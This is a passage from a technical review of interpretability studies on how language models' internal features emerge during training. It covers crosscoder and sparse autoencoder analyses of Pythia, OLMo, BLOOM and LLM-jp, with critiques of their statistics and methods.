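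Of the three feature types, context-sensitive features come closest to abstract semantic features. Two of Ge and colleagues' individual examples respond to computer-related topics and to reviews by critics. But the rule only requires a feature to be active often within a few contexts, about 200 times per sample. A feature active throughout French text or computer code would also qualify, and it might depend on vocabulary or punctuation instead of meaning. The three types together make up less than 6% of the dictionary, so even if the model learned them at completely separate times, the order of most features would still be unknown.

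### Agreement across a phrase

The crosscoder can also show which features the network uses for a particular task. Ge and colleagues took 1,000 sentences in which a phrase separates the subject from its verb, such as "The teachers near the desk are", and made a counterpart to each in which the grammatical number was changed. They then estimated each feature's contribution in Pythia-160M as

[f_i(x) − f_i(x̃)] · ∂m/∂f_i

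Here x is the original sentence, x̃ is its counterpart, and m measures the preference for the right verb form. The derivative is an average over ten points between the two sentences. For example, if a feature's activation is 2 for "teachers" and 0 for "teacher", and each unit adds 0.3 to the preference, the feature contributes 0.6.

The main contributing features emerged in a plausible order. A feature for plural nouns and one for only plural subjects came first, followed by a feature for compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk". Two features that mark the end of such a phrase came last, one more accurate than the other.

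During training, the largest contributor alternated between the feature for following phrases and the two features for phrase endings. The network's method therefore kept changing after it had begun to get the verbs right. A behavioural test would miss these changes because it records only how often the network gets the verb right.

Ge and colleagues confirmed at checkpoints throughout training that the features matter for agreement. Removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked features was enough to disrupt agreement, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. Testing throughout training is an advantage because removing parts of a finished model shows only what a behaviour depends on at that checkpoint, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes in its discussion of induction heads.

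The method worked less well on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, such as "After Ana and Luis sat down, Luis passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Ana". Removing the top features lowered performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task depends on interactions among many features, and acknowledge that the tasks they could explain are fairly simple.

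The agreement result is good evidence that models learn some grammatical features before others. A model could learn which nouns are plural one word at a time, but it has to combine several words to recognise the end of a phrase. The comparison includes no feature for meaning, so the result doesn't show whether models learn syntax before semantics.

### How strong is the link with complexity?

The broadest claim in the paper is that complex features tend to emerge later. To test it, Ge and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 emergent features and gave Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, ten text excerpts for each. The excerpts contained the tokens on which the feature was most active, together with 100 surrounding tokens. The model summarised what the feature detects and rated its complexity, with decimals allowed, on this scale:

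| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | A single word or token |
| 2 | Synonyms, or words of the same class |
| 3 | Phrases, categories or sentence structures |
| 4 | High-level semantic structure |
| 5 | Varied contexts with a common theme |

The correlation between this rating and the time of the feature's peak was 0.309 (p = 0.002). A correlation this large would be rare in a sample of 100 if complexity and peak time were unrelated. But the relationship is not strong, since complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variance in peak time (0.309 squared is 0.095). The estimate is also imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for this sample runs from a correlation of about 0.12, which would account for between 1 and 2% of the variance, to one of about 0.48, which would account for about 23%.

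With a correlation of this size, the more complex of two randomly chosen features will peak later only somewhat more often than not. Complex features can still peak later on average, but this rules out the network finishing with simple features before it develops complex ones.

Excluding the features that exist from initialisation probably lowers the correlation, since many of them respond to single tokens and would have been rated 1. But the network did not learn those features, so the result is more meaningful without them.

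The scale is a bigger problem for the common account than the size of the correlation. It runs from single tokens to broad themes and mixes grammar with meaning. A feature for adverbs and a feature for words that mean "large" could both receive a 2, though the first is about syntax and the second about word meaning. Categories and sentence structures share a rating of 3. The top of the scale is mostly semantic, so a tendency for syntax to precede abstract meaning would contribute to the correlation. A tendency for features of single words to precede features of longer passages would also contribute, even if there were no difference in timing between grammar and meaning.

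Labelling the same features in two ways, as syntactic or semantic and by how much text is needed to recognise them, would help to distinguish these possibilities. If syntactic features still peaked earlier than semantic ones that need the same amount of text, the common account would have much better support.

### Why do induction features appear so late?

Induction features provide a check on the crosscoder's dates, because researchers have dated induction heads in other ways. Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is equivalent to Pythia steps 1,200 to 2,400. Other studies give earlier dates.

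Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes B (sequences per step) and context sizes C (tokens per sequence). They found that the step U at which induction heads begin to form follows a simple formula:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference. The formula's predictions in tokens correlated with the observed dates at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, including Pythia. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives a date of about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 in seven Pythia models. Ge and colleagues' period of 10,000 to 100,000 steps is at least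 four times as late as any of these dates, and mostly far later.

Part of the gap probably comes from comparing different events. The formula gives the point when a head's attention to the right token starts to rise, while the crosscoder periods seem to reflect when features are strong, so both dates could be right.

The features may also be more specialised than the heads, which can copy any repeated token. Ge and colleagues found 827 induction features in ordinary text. If many of them respond to particular kinds of repetition, such as names in news stories or variables in code, they could keep forming long after the model has learned the general copying rule.

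A third explanation is that the crosscoder sometimes splits one lasting feature into several short-lived ones. In the largest Pythia-160M dictionary, Ge and colleagues found three features that all respond to long passages with repeated text and contribute to induction. Each exists for one continuous stretch of training, and the stretches don't overlap. They then searched dictionaries of different sizes for similar directions. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one active feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries split the concept among more features. Anyone who looked only at the last of these features would date the concept far too late.

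Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that are often active. They documented it in Pythia-160M, whereas the 827 induction features come from Pythia-6.9B. Splitting could explain some of the late dates but is unlikely to explain most of them.

Some of the late features might instead belong to a more abstract mechanism that develops out of induction. Yin and Steinhardt also studied function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt, such as replacing words with their opposites. In Pythia, these heads appeared around step 16,000, within the period that Ge and colleagues give for induction features. Many had started as induction heads, but none later became induction heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced the models' ability to learn tasks from examples much more than removing induction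 heads did, especially in larger models. It is not known whether any of Ge and colleagues' induction features depend on function-vector heads.

The dates for previous-token features are a reason not to compare crosscoder dates directly with head dates. An induction head usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that records each token's predecessor, yet previous-token features appear in the crosscoder at steps 1,000 to 5,000, no earlier than the induction heads. Either the decoder norms lag behind the formation of the features, or the records that induction heads use are in layers below the one that Ge and colleagues examined in Pythia-6.9B. Their crosscoders for all 12 layers of Pythia-160M could help decide between these explanations. If previous-token features in the lower layers started before the induction heads in that model, the choice of layer would explain the late dates. If they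 didn't, lagging norms would be the likelier cause.

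## Features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM

A decoder norm shows how strongly a feature is present, but not whether the model relies on it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore compared features by how much they help a model choose the right verb form for its subject. In Pythia-1B, the features that mattered most early in training responded to particular words and word endings, and some of the later ones responded to broader classes such as prepositions. The set of features that mattered most kept changing after the model had learned to choose the right verb form. OLMo-1B doesn't clearly follow the same order. A study of agreement also can't show whether models learn grammar before meaning.

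### Choosing the checkpoints

Each of their crosscoders covers only two or three checkpoints, so the choice of checkpoints matters a great deal. They chose them using two measurements, the first of which was accuracy on test items. Each item gives the start of a sentence and two possible next tokens, such as "have" and "has" after "The octopi". For Pythia and OLMo, they took 3,577 items from BLiMP, some with a regular or irregular plural subject and others with a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer". The second measurement was the cosine similarity between different checkpoints' middle-layer activations on the same items, which is low if the model's internal representations have changed a lot.

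Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50%, or chance, at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. It improved first on irregular plurals, by about 1 billion tokens, and then on sentences with a distracting clause, by 4 billion. OLMo-1B improved at 2 billion tokens, changed again at 4 billion and mostly levelled off after 33 billion. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, improved at 6 billion and levelled off after 55 billion. In all three models, the activations kept changing after accuracy stopped rising.

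| Model | Layer examined | Checkpoints, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 8 of 16 | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 8 of 16 | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 12 of 24 | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

For each model, they trained one crosscoder on the last three checkpoints and others on neighbouring pairs. Every dictionary has 16,384 features.

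The gaps between checkpoints make it hard to tell exactly when a feature became important. For Pythia, the comparison includes no checkpoints between step 2,000 (4 billion tokens) and the final step, 143,000 (286 billion tokens). A feature that matters only at the final checkpoint could have become important at any step in between.

The Pythia crosscoder also fits the final checkpoint worst. Replacing the middle-layer activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The researchers attribute the small increases at early checkpoints to those models' already high loss, but the increase at the final checkpoint still means that the crosscoder leaves out much of what the finished model uses.

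### Measuring a feature's effect

Removing thousands of features one at a time to measure their indirect effects would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated each effect from gradients:

IE ≈ (0 − a) · (average of ∂m/∂a)

Here m is the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one, a is the feature's activation, and the average covers ten evenly spaced points between zero and a. If a is 2 and each unit of activation lowers m by 0.3, the estimate is (0 − 2) · (−0.3) = 0.6, so the feature helps the model favor the right verb. The researchers averaged the estimates over many test items and set averages below 0.1 to zero.

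They then calculated how each feature's effect was distributed across the three checkpoints, which they call its Relative Indirect Effect:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

One Pythia feature is active on the word piece "ans", as in "vans". Its Relative Indirect Effect is [0.53, 0.33, 0.15] at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Each value is the feature's indirect effect at that checkpoint divided by the sum of its effects at all three, and the values add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The feature's indirect effect is about three and a half times as large at the first checkpoint as at the last, and the researchers class it as shared between the 1 and 4 billion token checkpoints.

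The shares don't measure the size of the effects, because effects ten times as large would give the same three numbers. They also don't distinguish features that help from features that harm, because the formula uses absolute values. And they could make features seem to develop later than they do if the model's overall preference for the right verb grows. Suppose a feature contributes 0.2 to a total preference of 1 at an early checkpoint, and 0.4 to a total of 4 at a late one. Two thirds of its effect is then at the late checkpoint, although its contribution has fallen from a fifth of the total to a tenth.

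To check the estimates, the researchers removed the ten most important features for each task one at a time and measured the actual effect of each removal at two checkpoints. The ratio of the two effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with Relative Indirect Effect in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. The correlations with relative decoder norm were lower, at 0.787 and 0.843. These results suggest that the gradient estimates are accurate and that how strongly a feature is present only partly predicts how much the model uses it.

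### From word endings to prepositions

The table shows some of the most important features in the three-checkpoint comparison for Pythia.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
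| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Word endings help with agreement because a noun that ends in "ists", for example, is almost always plural. A feature for plural nouns in general would help with many more words. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from detecting specific tokens to detecting more abstract grammatical classes, and that this shift continues after accuracy has levelled off.

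The second part of this conclusion is well supported. When they plotted the 100 most important features, many mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, but many others mattered at only one. The model therefore changed how it handled agreement without becoming much more accurate, as Ge and colleagues also found in Pythia-160M.

The evidence for growing abstraction is weaker because it depends on labels that the researchers wrote by hand after reading the text on which each feature was most active. They wrote the labels without seeing the Relative Indirect Effects, so they couldn't have fitted them to the expected order. But they labelled only the ten most important features at each checkpoint, so a comparison of three checkpoints covers at most 30 of the 16,384 features.

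The full list of labels also shows a less clear pattern than the examples in the table. Of the nine features whose effect is mostly at 286 billion tokens, two respond to line breaks, and these are hardly more abstract than a feature for "ists". Three respond to names, one each to prepositions, nouns formed from verbs, and plural nouns in technical writing, and one has no label.

Some of the dates also depend on which checkpoints the crosscoder was trained on. In the comparison of three checkpoints, the feature for plural nouns that refer to people has only 2% of its effect at 1 billion tokens. But a crosscoder trained on just the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens has a feature for regular plural nouns that refer to groups of people, with all of its effect at 1 billion. The model may therefore have had features for groups of nouns at the same time as features for particular endings.

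In OLMo, some features follow the expected order. Two features, one for the main noun in a noun phrase and one for plural nouns that describe people's jobs or attributes, have no measurable effect at 4 billion tokens but matter about equally at 33 billion and 3 trillion. However, a feature for nouns formed from verbs has an effect only at 4 billion tokens, the first of the three checkpoints, whereas this class of feature is among the last to appear in Pythia. The OLMo feature may respond mainly to endings such as "-ance" and "-ion", in which case it does something different from the Pythia feature despite their similar labels. Of the seven features that matter mostly at 3 trillion tokens, three respond to line breaks and two have no label.

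These results don't show whether models learn meaning after grammar, because the researchers selected features by their effect on agreement. A feature for weather or law would rarely help a model choose between "is" and "are", so it would not reach the top ten however early it formed. The comparison includes meaning only where it helps identify the subject's number, as in the feature "plural nouns for people", which combines a grammatical category with a type of word meaning.

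### Shared features across languages

BLOOM's training text includes 46 natural languages, so researchers can use it to test whether a model first learns separate features for each language and later replaces them with shared ones. Bayazit and colleagues tested agreement in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi, and concluded that language-specific features merge during training.

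Relative pronouns are one of their better examples. Comparing the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens, they found an English-only feature for "that" with effects at both checkpoints, and a feature for words like "who" and "that" in five languages that had an effect only at 6 billion. The shared feature therefore became important after the English one. It seems to have been added to the English feature instead of replacing it, since the comparison of 55 and 341 billion tokens still includes an English-only feature for "that".

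Several other shared features were already in use at 6 billion tokens. One is active on words for "boss" in several languages, including "chef" in French and "jefe" in Spanish, and its shares at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. It is the closest of the study's labelled features to an abstract semantic feature, yet it matters at least as much at the first of these checkpoints as at the last. The researchers suggest that it ranks highly because "boss" is a common noun in the test sentences. They also say that a shared feature for combinations such as an adjective followed by a preposition is a product of the final stages, but its shares at the same checkpoints are similar, at 0.32, 0.31 and 0.37.

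To measure sharing more generally, the researchers took the ten most important features for each language and counted how many each pair of languages had in common. For number agreement, the features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped moderately at 6 billion tokens, slightly less at 55 billion and much more at 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages.

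The rise at 341 billion tokens looks like the strongest evidence for merging, but the labels don't show that the shared features are grammatical. The English and French lists share at least seven features that have almost all their effect at 341 billion tokens. Two respond to punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no label. Those five may carry grammatical information that the researchers couldn't recognise, or respond to something about the format of the text.

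Bayazit and colleagues report that most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages comes from punctuation and brackets. They suggest that Hindi shares less because its agreement is more complex, as verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, and they note that Hindi makes up only a small part of the training text. Many of the labelled Hindi features respond to verb endings and possessive markers. The crosscoder's own training text was only 2% Hindi, about 8 million tokens, so the dictionary may have missed some features that Hindi shares with other languages.

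Other studies of BLOOM also find that sharing between languages increases during training, although they measure different things. In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) used probes to find the 50 neurons (individual entries in the list of activations) most informative about a grammatical property, such as number or gender, in each language. The overlap between languages tended to grow during training. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared the parts of a larger BLOOM model that produce agreement in different languages. These parts also became more similar overall, though for some pairs of languages the similarity levelled off early.

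The dip at 55 billion tokens is much less certain because it is small and occurs at one checkpoint. A top-ten list can also exaggerate small changes. If two shared features drop from ninth and tenth place to eleventh and twelfth in one language, the overlap falls by two even if their effects have barely changed.

Wang and colleagues found a much larger drop in the same size of BLOOM, but at a different time. At step 400,000, or roughly 220 billion tokens, almost no neurons overlapped, though the overlap later recovered. The model also did worse in English at that step. They suggest that smaller models may pass through poor configurations during training, but also that the checkpoint may be faulty. A fault is plausible because they found duplicate files among the public checkpoints for two other sizes of BLOOM. Bayazit and colleagues didn't use a checkpoint near that step, so this drop can't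 explain their dip.

More frequent checkpoints would help show whether the dip is real. BLOOM's are so far apart that *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), a study of how shared neurons replace language-specific ones, trained an additional model on 16 languages and saved it every 5,000 steps.

### Is the preposition feature really late?

The preposition feature has the most puzzling timing in Pythia, with 99% of its effect at 286 billion tokens. Probes on BERT could identify parts of speech after little more than 1 billion tokens. BERT is a different kind of model, but prepositions are also easy to recognise. Only a few dozen are common, so a probe could learn them almost as a list of words.

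One explanation is that Pythia has this information early but starts to use it for agreement much later. In "The granddaughters of every customer", the word "of" is a clue that "customer" isn't the subject. Pythia already handled most sentences like this at 4 billion tokens, so it must have had another method. It could have come to rely on prepositions later, as it changed other parts of its method after accuracy levelled off.

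Alternatively, Pythia may at first represent each preposition separately and only later develop one direction for all of them. A probe could succeed at both stages, because it can combine separate directions into one classifier. The later checkpoint would then have a new feature for information the model already represented.

The late date could also be an artefact of the crosscoder. A feature has the same activation at every checkpoint, so its effect can differ between checkpoints only if its decoder direction differs or the later layers respond to it differently. If the crosscoder sets the decoder norm to zero at 4 billion tokens, the estimated effect there will be zero, regardless of how the model processes prepositions. Bayazit and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the decoder norm, and Minder and colleagues showed that this type of penalty can make a feature seem absent from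 a model that contains it.

A late preposition feature also appears in the crosscoder trained only on the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, and it again has an effect only at the later checkpoint. It is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one dictionary, although both crosscoders use the same penalty, which could cause the same error in both. The label for this second feature mentions "a larger variety of prepositions", which may mean that other features covered some of them earlier.

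The feature for "man" is another reason to suspect the dictionary. Its share is 0.52 at 1 billion tokens, 0.01 at 4 billion and 0.46 at 286 billion. It seems more likely that another dictionary entry captured the same information at 4 billion than that the model stopped using this information and then started again. If so, the same could also have happened with prepositions.

Minder and colleagues developed a test for such errors, called latent scaling. Applied to Pythia, it would take the feature's activation f and its final decoder direction d, and find the multiplier β that best fits the activations h at each checkpoint:

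β = the value that minimises Σ ‖β · f(x) · d − h(x)‖²

The ratio of β at 4 billion tokens to β at 286 billion would be near zero if the feature were new at the later checkpoint and near one if it were equally strong at both. But Minder and colleagues compared a model before and after chat training, and directions may rotate much more between these two Pythia checkpoints. A low ratio could therefore mean that the preposition direction had rotated, rather than that the feature was new.

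A more informative test would train a probe for prepositions on layer 8 at 4 billion tokens, remove the direction it finds, and measure agreement accuracy again. If accuracy fell, the model was already using prepositions and the crosscoder's date would be wrong. If the probe worked but removing its direction made no difference, the better explanation would be that the model represents prepositions by then but only starts using them for agreement later. The probe would have to work on prepositions left out of its training, because otherwise it might only have memorised a list.

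## Counting token and concept features with a separate dictionary at each checkpoint

A crosscoder can misdate when a feature appears because its checkpoints share one dictionary, and its sparsity penalty can make a weak feature look absent. Researchers can avoid this by training a separate SAE at each checkpoint, then either counting the features of each kind in each dictionary or matching features between dictionaries. These counts seem to be the most direct evidence that token-level features come before concept features. However, an untrained network already distinguishes tokens, so part of this order exists before training, and none of the studies treats syntactic features as a separate class.

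### A hand count in a Japanese–English model

Inaba and colleagues counted features in LLM-jp-3 1.8B, a next-token model with 24 layers. Its training text is mostly English (950 billion tokens) and Japanese (592 billion). They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 features on the output of layer 12 at each of six checkpoints: steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. They collected up to 50 texts that activated each feature most strongly. They read the texts for the first 100 features in each SAE and sorted those features by hand into four classes.

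| Class | What the feature is active on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | The same token every time | "morning" |
| Concept-level, synonymy | Expressions with the same meaning | "dark" in English and Japanese |
| Concept-level, semantic similarity | Expressions with related meanings | The smell, colour or state of a substance |
| Uninterpretable | No visible pattern | "Earl", "18" and "pollution" |

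At the earliest checkpoints, most features were active on apparently random tokens. Token-level features became more common up to the middle of training, and concept-level features became more common from the middle to the end. Uninterpretable features declined steadily. Inaba and colleagues concluded that the model learns about particular tokens before abstract concepts.

The samples are small, however. If 30 of 100 features are token-level, the standard error is √(0.3 · 0.7 / 100) = 0.046, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 21 to 39%. For the difference between two such samples, the margin is about 13 points either way, so a rise from 30 to 40% could easily be chance, while a rise from 10 to 40% is too large for that. Labelling by hand adds some further uncertainty, as Inaba and colleagues acknowledge.

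The checkpoints also date the change only to within a factor of ten. A larger model from the same family was trained on about 2 trillion tokens. If the 1.8B model was too, each of its steps covers about 2 million tokens, nearly the same as a Pythia step. Ge and colleagues saw previous-token features form in Pythia between steps 1,000 and 5,000, a period that would then fall entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints of the 1.8B model.

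A bigger problem for the common account is that the concept-level classes don't separate grammar from meaning. At step 10,000, the synonymy class included a feature for proper nouns, which share a grammatical category but are not synonyms. A growing number of concept-level features therefore doesn't show whether grammar or meaning came first. The same dictionary also had a feature for Japanese descriptions of a person's birth and upbringing, so at least one feature for the content of a phrase existed alongside the token-level ones.

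### From hand labels to entropy

Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, the published version of the study, replaced the hand count with automatic measures. This let them cover every layer of five models with 150 million to 3.7 billion weights. For each feature, they collected the tokens on which its activation exceeded 70% of its maximum, and calculated how varied these tokens were:

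H_token = −Σ f(v) · log f(v)

Here f(v) is the share of the feature's activations that come from token v. They then grouped tokens with similar meanings into clusters, using the lists of numbers that the 3.7B model assigns to tokens at its input, and calculated the same quantity for the clusters, H_semantic. The two combine into a score they call monosemanticity:

R = 1 − H_semantic / H_token

In their example, 50% of a feature's activations are on "dog", 40% on "cat" and 10% on "hat". With logarithms to base 10, H_token is 0.41. "Dog" and "cat" form one cluster with 90% of the activations, so H_semantic is 0.14 and R is 0.66. If the feature were active only on "dog" and "cat", H_semantic would be zero and R would be 1.

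But R is also 1, by definition, for a feature that is active on a single token. A perfect token-level feature and a perfect concept-level feature get the same score, so a rise in monosemanticity can't show a shift from one to the other. The score is also erratic for features that are almost token-level. A feature active on "cat" 99% of the time and on the unrelated "hat" 1% of the time has two equal entropies and scores 0, although it differs very little from a feature active only on "cat", which scores 1.

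The published version no longer includes the finding that tokens come before concepts, and its main finding is about languages. Inaba and colleagues call a feature English or Japanese if over 90% of its activations come from text in that language, and mixed otherwise. In layer 14 of the 3.7B model, the features went through three stages.

| Training tokens | Mixed-language features | Monosemanticity |
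|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 billion | Most of the dictionary | Low |
| 0.4 to 4 billion | Share falls sharply | Rises markedly |
| Over 4 billion | Share rises again | Stays high |

The mixed features in the first stage are mostly noise, while those in the last stage often respond to the same meaning in both languages. One feature in the finished model is active on "assign", "assigned" and the Japanese equivalent. This slow change resembles the growth of shared features in BLOOM. At about 40 billion tokens, the share of mixed features was still low, and Inaba and colleagues chose that checkpoint for this reason.

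After 4 billion tokens, with most of its training still to come, the model had already grouped some words by meaning. One feature was active on "give", "gave" and "given", and another on the Japanese names of Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Pythia has trained on the same amount of text by about step 1,900. The model mainly lacked grouping across languages, which may come late because English and Japanese words seldom occur in the same passage, rather than because the shared meanings are especially abstract.

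The measure can also give abstract features low scores, because it compares tokens one at a time. A feature in layer 26 of the finished model is active on "stuccoed brick", "wood-frame" and "brick and sandstone", which all describe building materials, but it scores only 0.55. In the upper layers, monosemanticity fell late in training while features became active over longer stretches of text. The falling score could mean that these features were becoming more abstract. In the 150M model, the stretches lengthened less and the middle layers gained fewer mixed-language features, so the last stage seems to be weaker in small models.

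Inaba and colleagues also tested whether the late features matter for prediction. They ran the finished 3.7B model and its checkpoint at 40 billion tokens on the same text. They then rebuilt part of the finished model's layer-14 activations from 5,000 features of one type, scaled the result to a tenth, and added it to the checkpoint's activations. Bilingual features lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.43 to 21.96, while English features lowered it to 22.28 and Japanese features to 22.17. The bilingual features helped more than the English ones even on English text. The 2% reduction is modest, but it suggests that the bilingual features carry useful information that the checkpoint lacked.

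### Token features in an untrained network

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, found token-level features at step 0, before the model had been trained. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE at each checkpoint, starting from the weights of the previous checkpoint's SAE. Each SAE after the first needs less than a twentieth of the usual training, and a feature tends to keep its position in the dictionary. The main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M.

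One of Xu and colleagues' token-level features responds to "century". A concept-level feature for user authentication responds both to "authentication" and to the programming command "getRole()". Token-level features were typically present from the start, alongside many noisy features, while concept-level features formed gradually. Among the 256 individual features they followed, some token-level features kept the same token throughout training, while others switched to a different token or broadened into a concept. Noisy features could become either token-level or concept-level features, so training did add some token-level features.

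To measure how fully a feature has formed, they take the 25 tokens in context on which it is most active at the end of training, and look up the activations for the same 25 at every earlier checkpoint t:

M(t) = average similarity among the 25 activations − average similarity among random activations

If the 25 activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.8 and random activations have one of 0.3, M is 0.5. M was high from the beginning for token-level features, while for concept-level features it started lower, rose smoothly and levelled off. M was in between for features that represent different forms of one word, such as "arrive" and "arrives".

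The high starting values don't require any learning, because every "century" enters an untrained network as the same list of random numbers, and the activations are still similar a few layers later. The examples for user authentication are different tokens with unrelated lists, so their activations are no more alike than those of any other tokens until training makes them similar. The gap between the two kinds of feature at step 0 therefore comes from how a transformer represents its input, and isn't evidence of what the model learns first.

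This still leaves a conflict, because Inaba and colleagues found mostly random-looking features at steps 10 and 100. Part of the explanation may be that token-level features were a small share of the total, since Xu and colleagues also saw a lot of noise at the start. Even if none of the 100 features in a hand-labelled sample were token-level, the true share could be as high as 3%, or about 1,000 features in a dictionary of 32,768.

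The layers also differ: layer 4 is close to the input, whereas by layer 12 the model has mixed in more information from other tokens. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found that features from initialisation dominate the two lowest layers. But depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the published version of the Japanese–English study, monosemanticity rose during early training in every layer of the 3.7B model, including those near the input.

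The size of the dictionary could matter more. LLM-jp's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, three times the number of features in each SAE. In an untrained network, tokens are represented by random lists of numbers, so similar words have no common structure that would let them share a feature. An SAE with too few features may have to use one feature for several unrelated tokens. A reader would then call that feature uninterpretable, even though the network distinguishes them all. Inaba and colleagues offer a similar explanation for features in the lower layers of the finished model, where one feature responds to both "portion" and "platform".

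If this is right, the network already had the token information, and the early rise in token-level features partly reflects how well the SAE can separate tokens. A probe for token identity at step 10 would test this. So would an SAE with more entries than the vocabulary has tokens, which should find many token-level features at step 10 if the original dictionary was too small. Claims about the order of learning concern what training adds, so it would also help to train the same SAE on the untrained network and report only the increase over that baseline.

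### Applying the final dictionary to earlier checkpoints

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, looked for much broader features, such as ones for physics or law. They ran 26,074 exam questions through Pythia-12B and trained a small SAE on the activations at the last token of each question. The SAE has 512 features, only one of which can be active per question. A language model labelled each feature from ten questions, and the researchers kept the features whose activity was best predicted by their labels.

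They trained this SAE only on the final checkpoint and then applied it to 24 earlier ones. Fewer than 3% of the features were active at any point in the first 1,000 steps. The share first rose noticeably at step 5,000. It fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were somewhat active from the first steps, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000.

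This is weaker evidence that abstract meaning comes late than it appears, because a dictionary from the final checkpoint can detect a feature only if its direction is already close to the final one. A feature that exists at step 5,000 in a different direction would count as inactive. The fall of 32 points is easier to explain by such a change in direction than by the model losing a third of its subjects and then recovering them. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its representations, or that training may have been less effective for a while.

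The comparison between subjects is also shaky, because the researchers assigned features to subjects by how similar each feature's label was to the subject's name. One of the three best matches for history is labeled "Comparative Analysis". Economics and business share two of their three best matches, yet economics counts as early and business as late.

### Features that last

There is direct evidence that a feature's direction keeps changing after the feature forms. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched features between neighbouring checkpoints by whether they were active on the same tokens, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 over a sample of 20,000 tokens. This method can follow a feature even when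 its direction rotates, unlike a comparison of directions.

They concentrated on features that remained stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. By step 1,000, these features were already active on a similar set of tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were little closer to the final ones than random directions would be. Replacing the features' directions in the finished Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features (0.90 nats). A dictionary of final directions would probably have missed many of these features at step 1,000, although they were already present. Pythia-12B may behave differently, but the result is a strong reason not to read the percentages from the exam questions as the points at which features were learned.

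Of the lasting features, 73% in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M were present by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. About a third were weakly active at step 0. Stecher and colleagues infer that early training partly amplifies patterns already in the random weights. Initialisation may therefore influence more than single-token features, since these lasting features are active on many different tokens.

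They also have a disproportionately large effect on the loss. In Pythia-410M, removing all 49 raised the loss by 0.52 nats, while removing the same number of similarly broad features that had lasted for fewer checkpoints raised it by 0.14. In Pythia-160M, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57 nats, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

The lasting features include ones for word forms in the early layers, discourse markers (words that connect parts of a text) in the middle layers, and more abstract properties of discourse in the later layers. If the abstract ones were already present at step 1,000, they would be a clear exception to the rule that abstract features come last. The overall percentages don't show whether they were. They also can't show which features came first between steps 0 and 1,000, because there is no checkpoint in between.

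The definition of a lasting feature also biases the results towards early dates. To be stable at four of the six checkpoints, a feature has to exist by step 40,000, so one that formed at step 60,000 could never qualify, however important it became. The spacing of the checkpoints could also inflate Stecher and colleagues' estimate that features form, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The first 1,000 steps contain one interval between checkpoints, and the remaining 142,000 contain five. If matching errors produced the same number of apparent new features in every interval, the rate per step would be 28 times higher in the first 1,000 steps even if no features had really changed.

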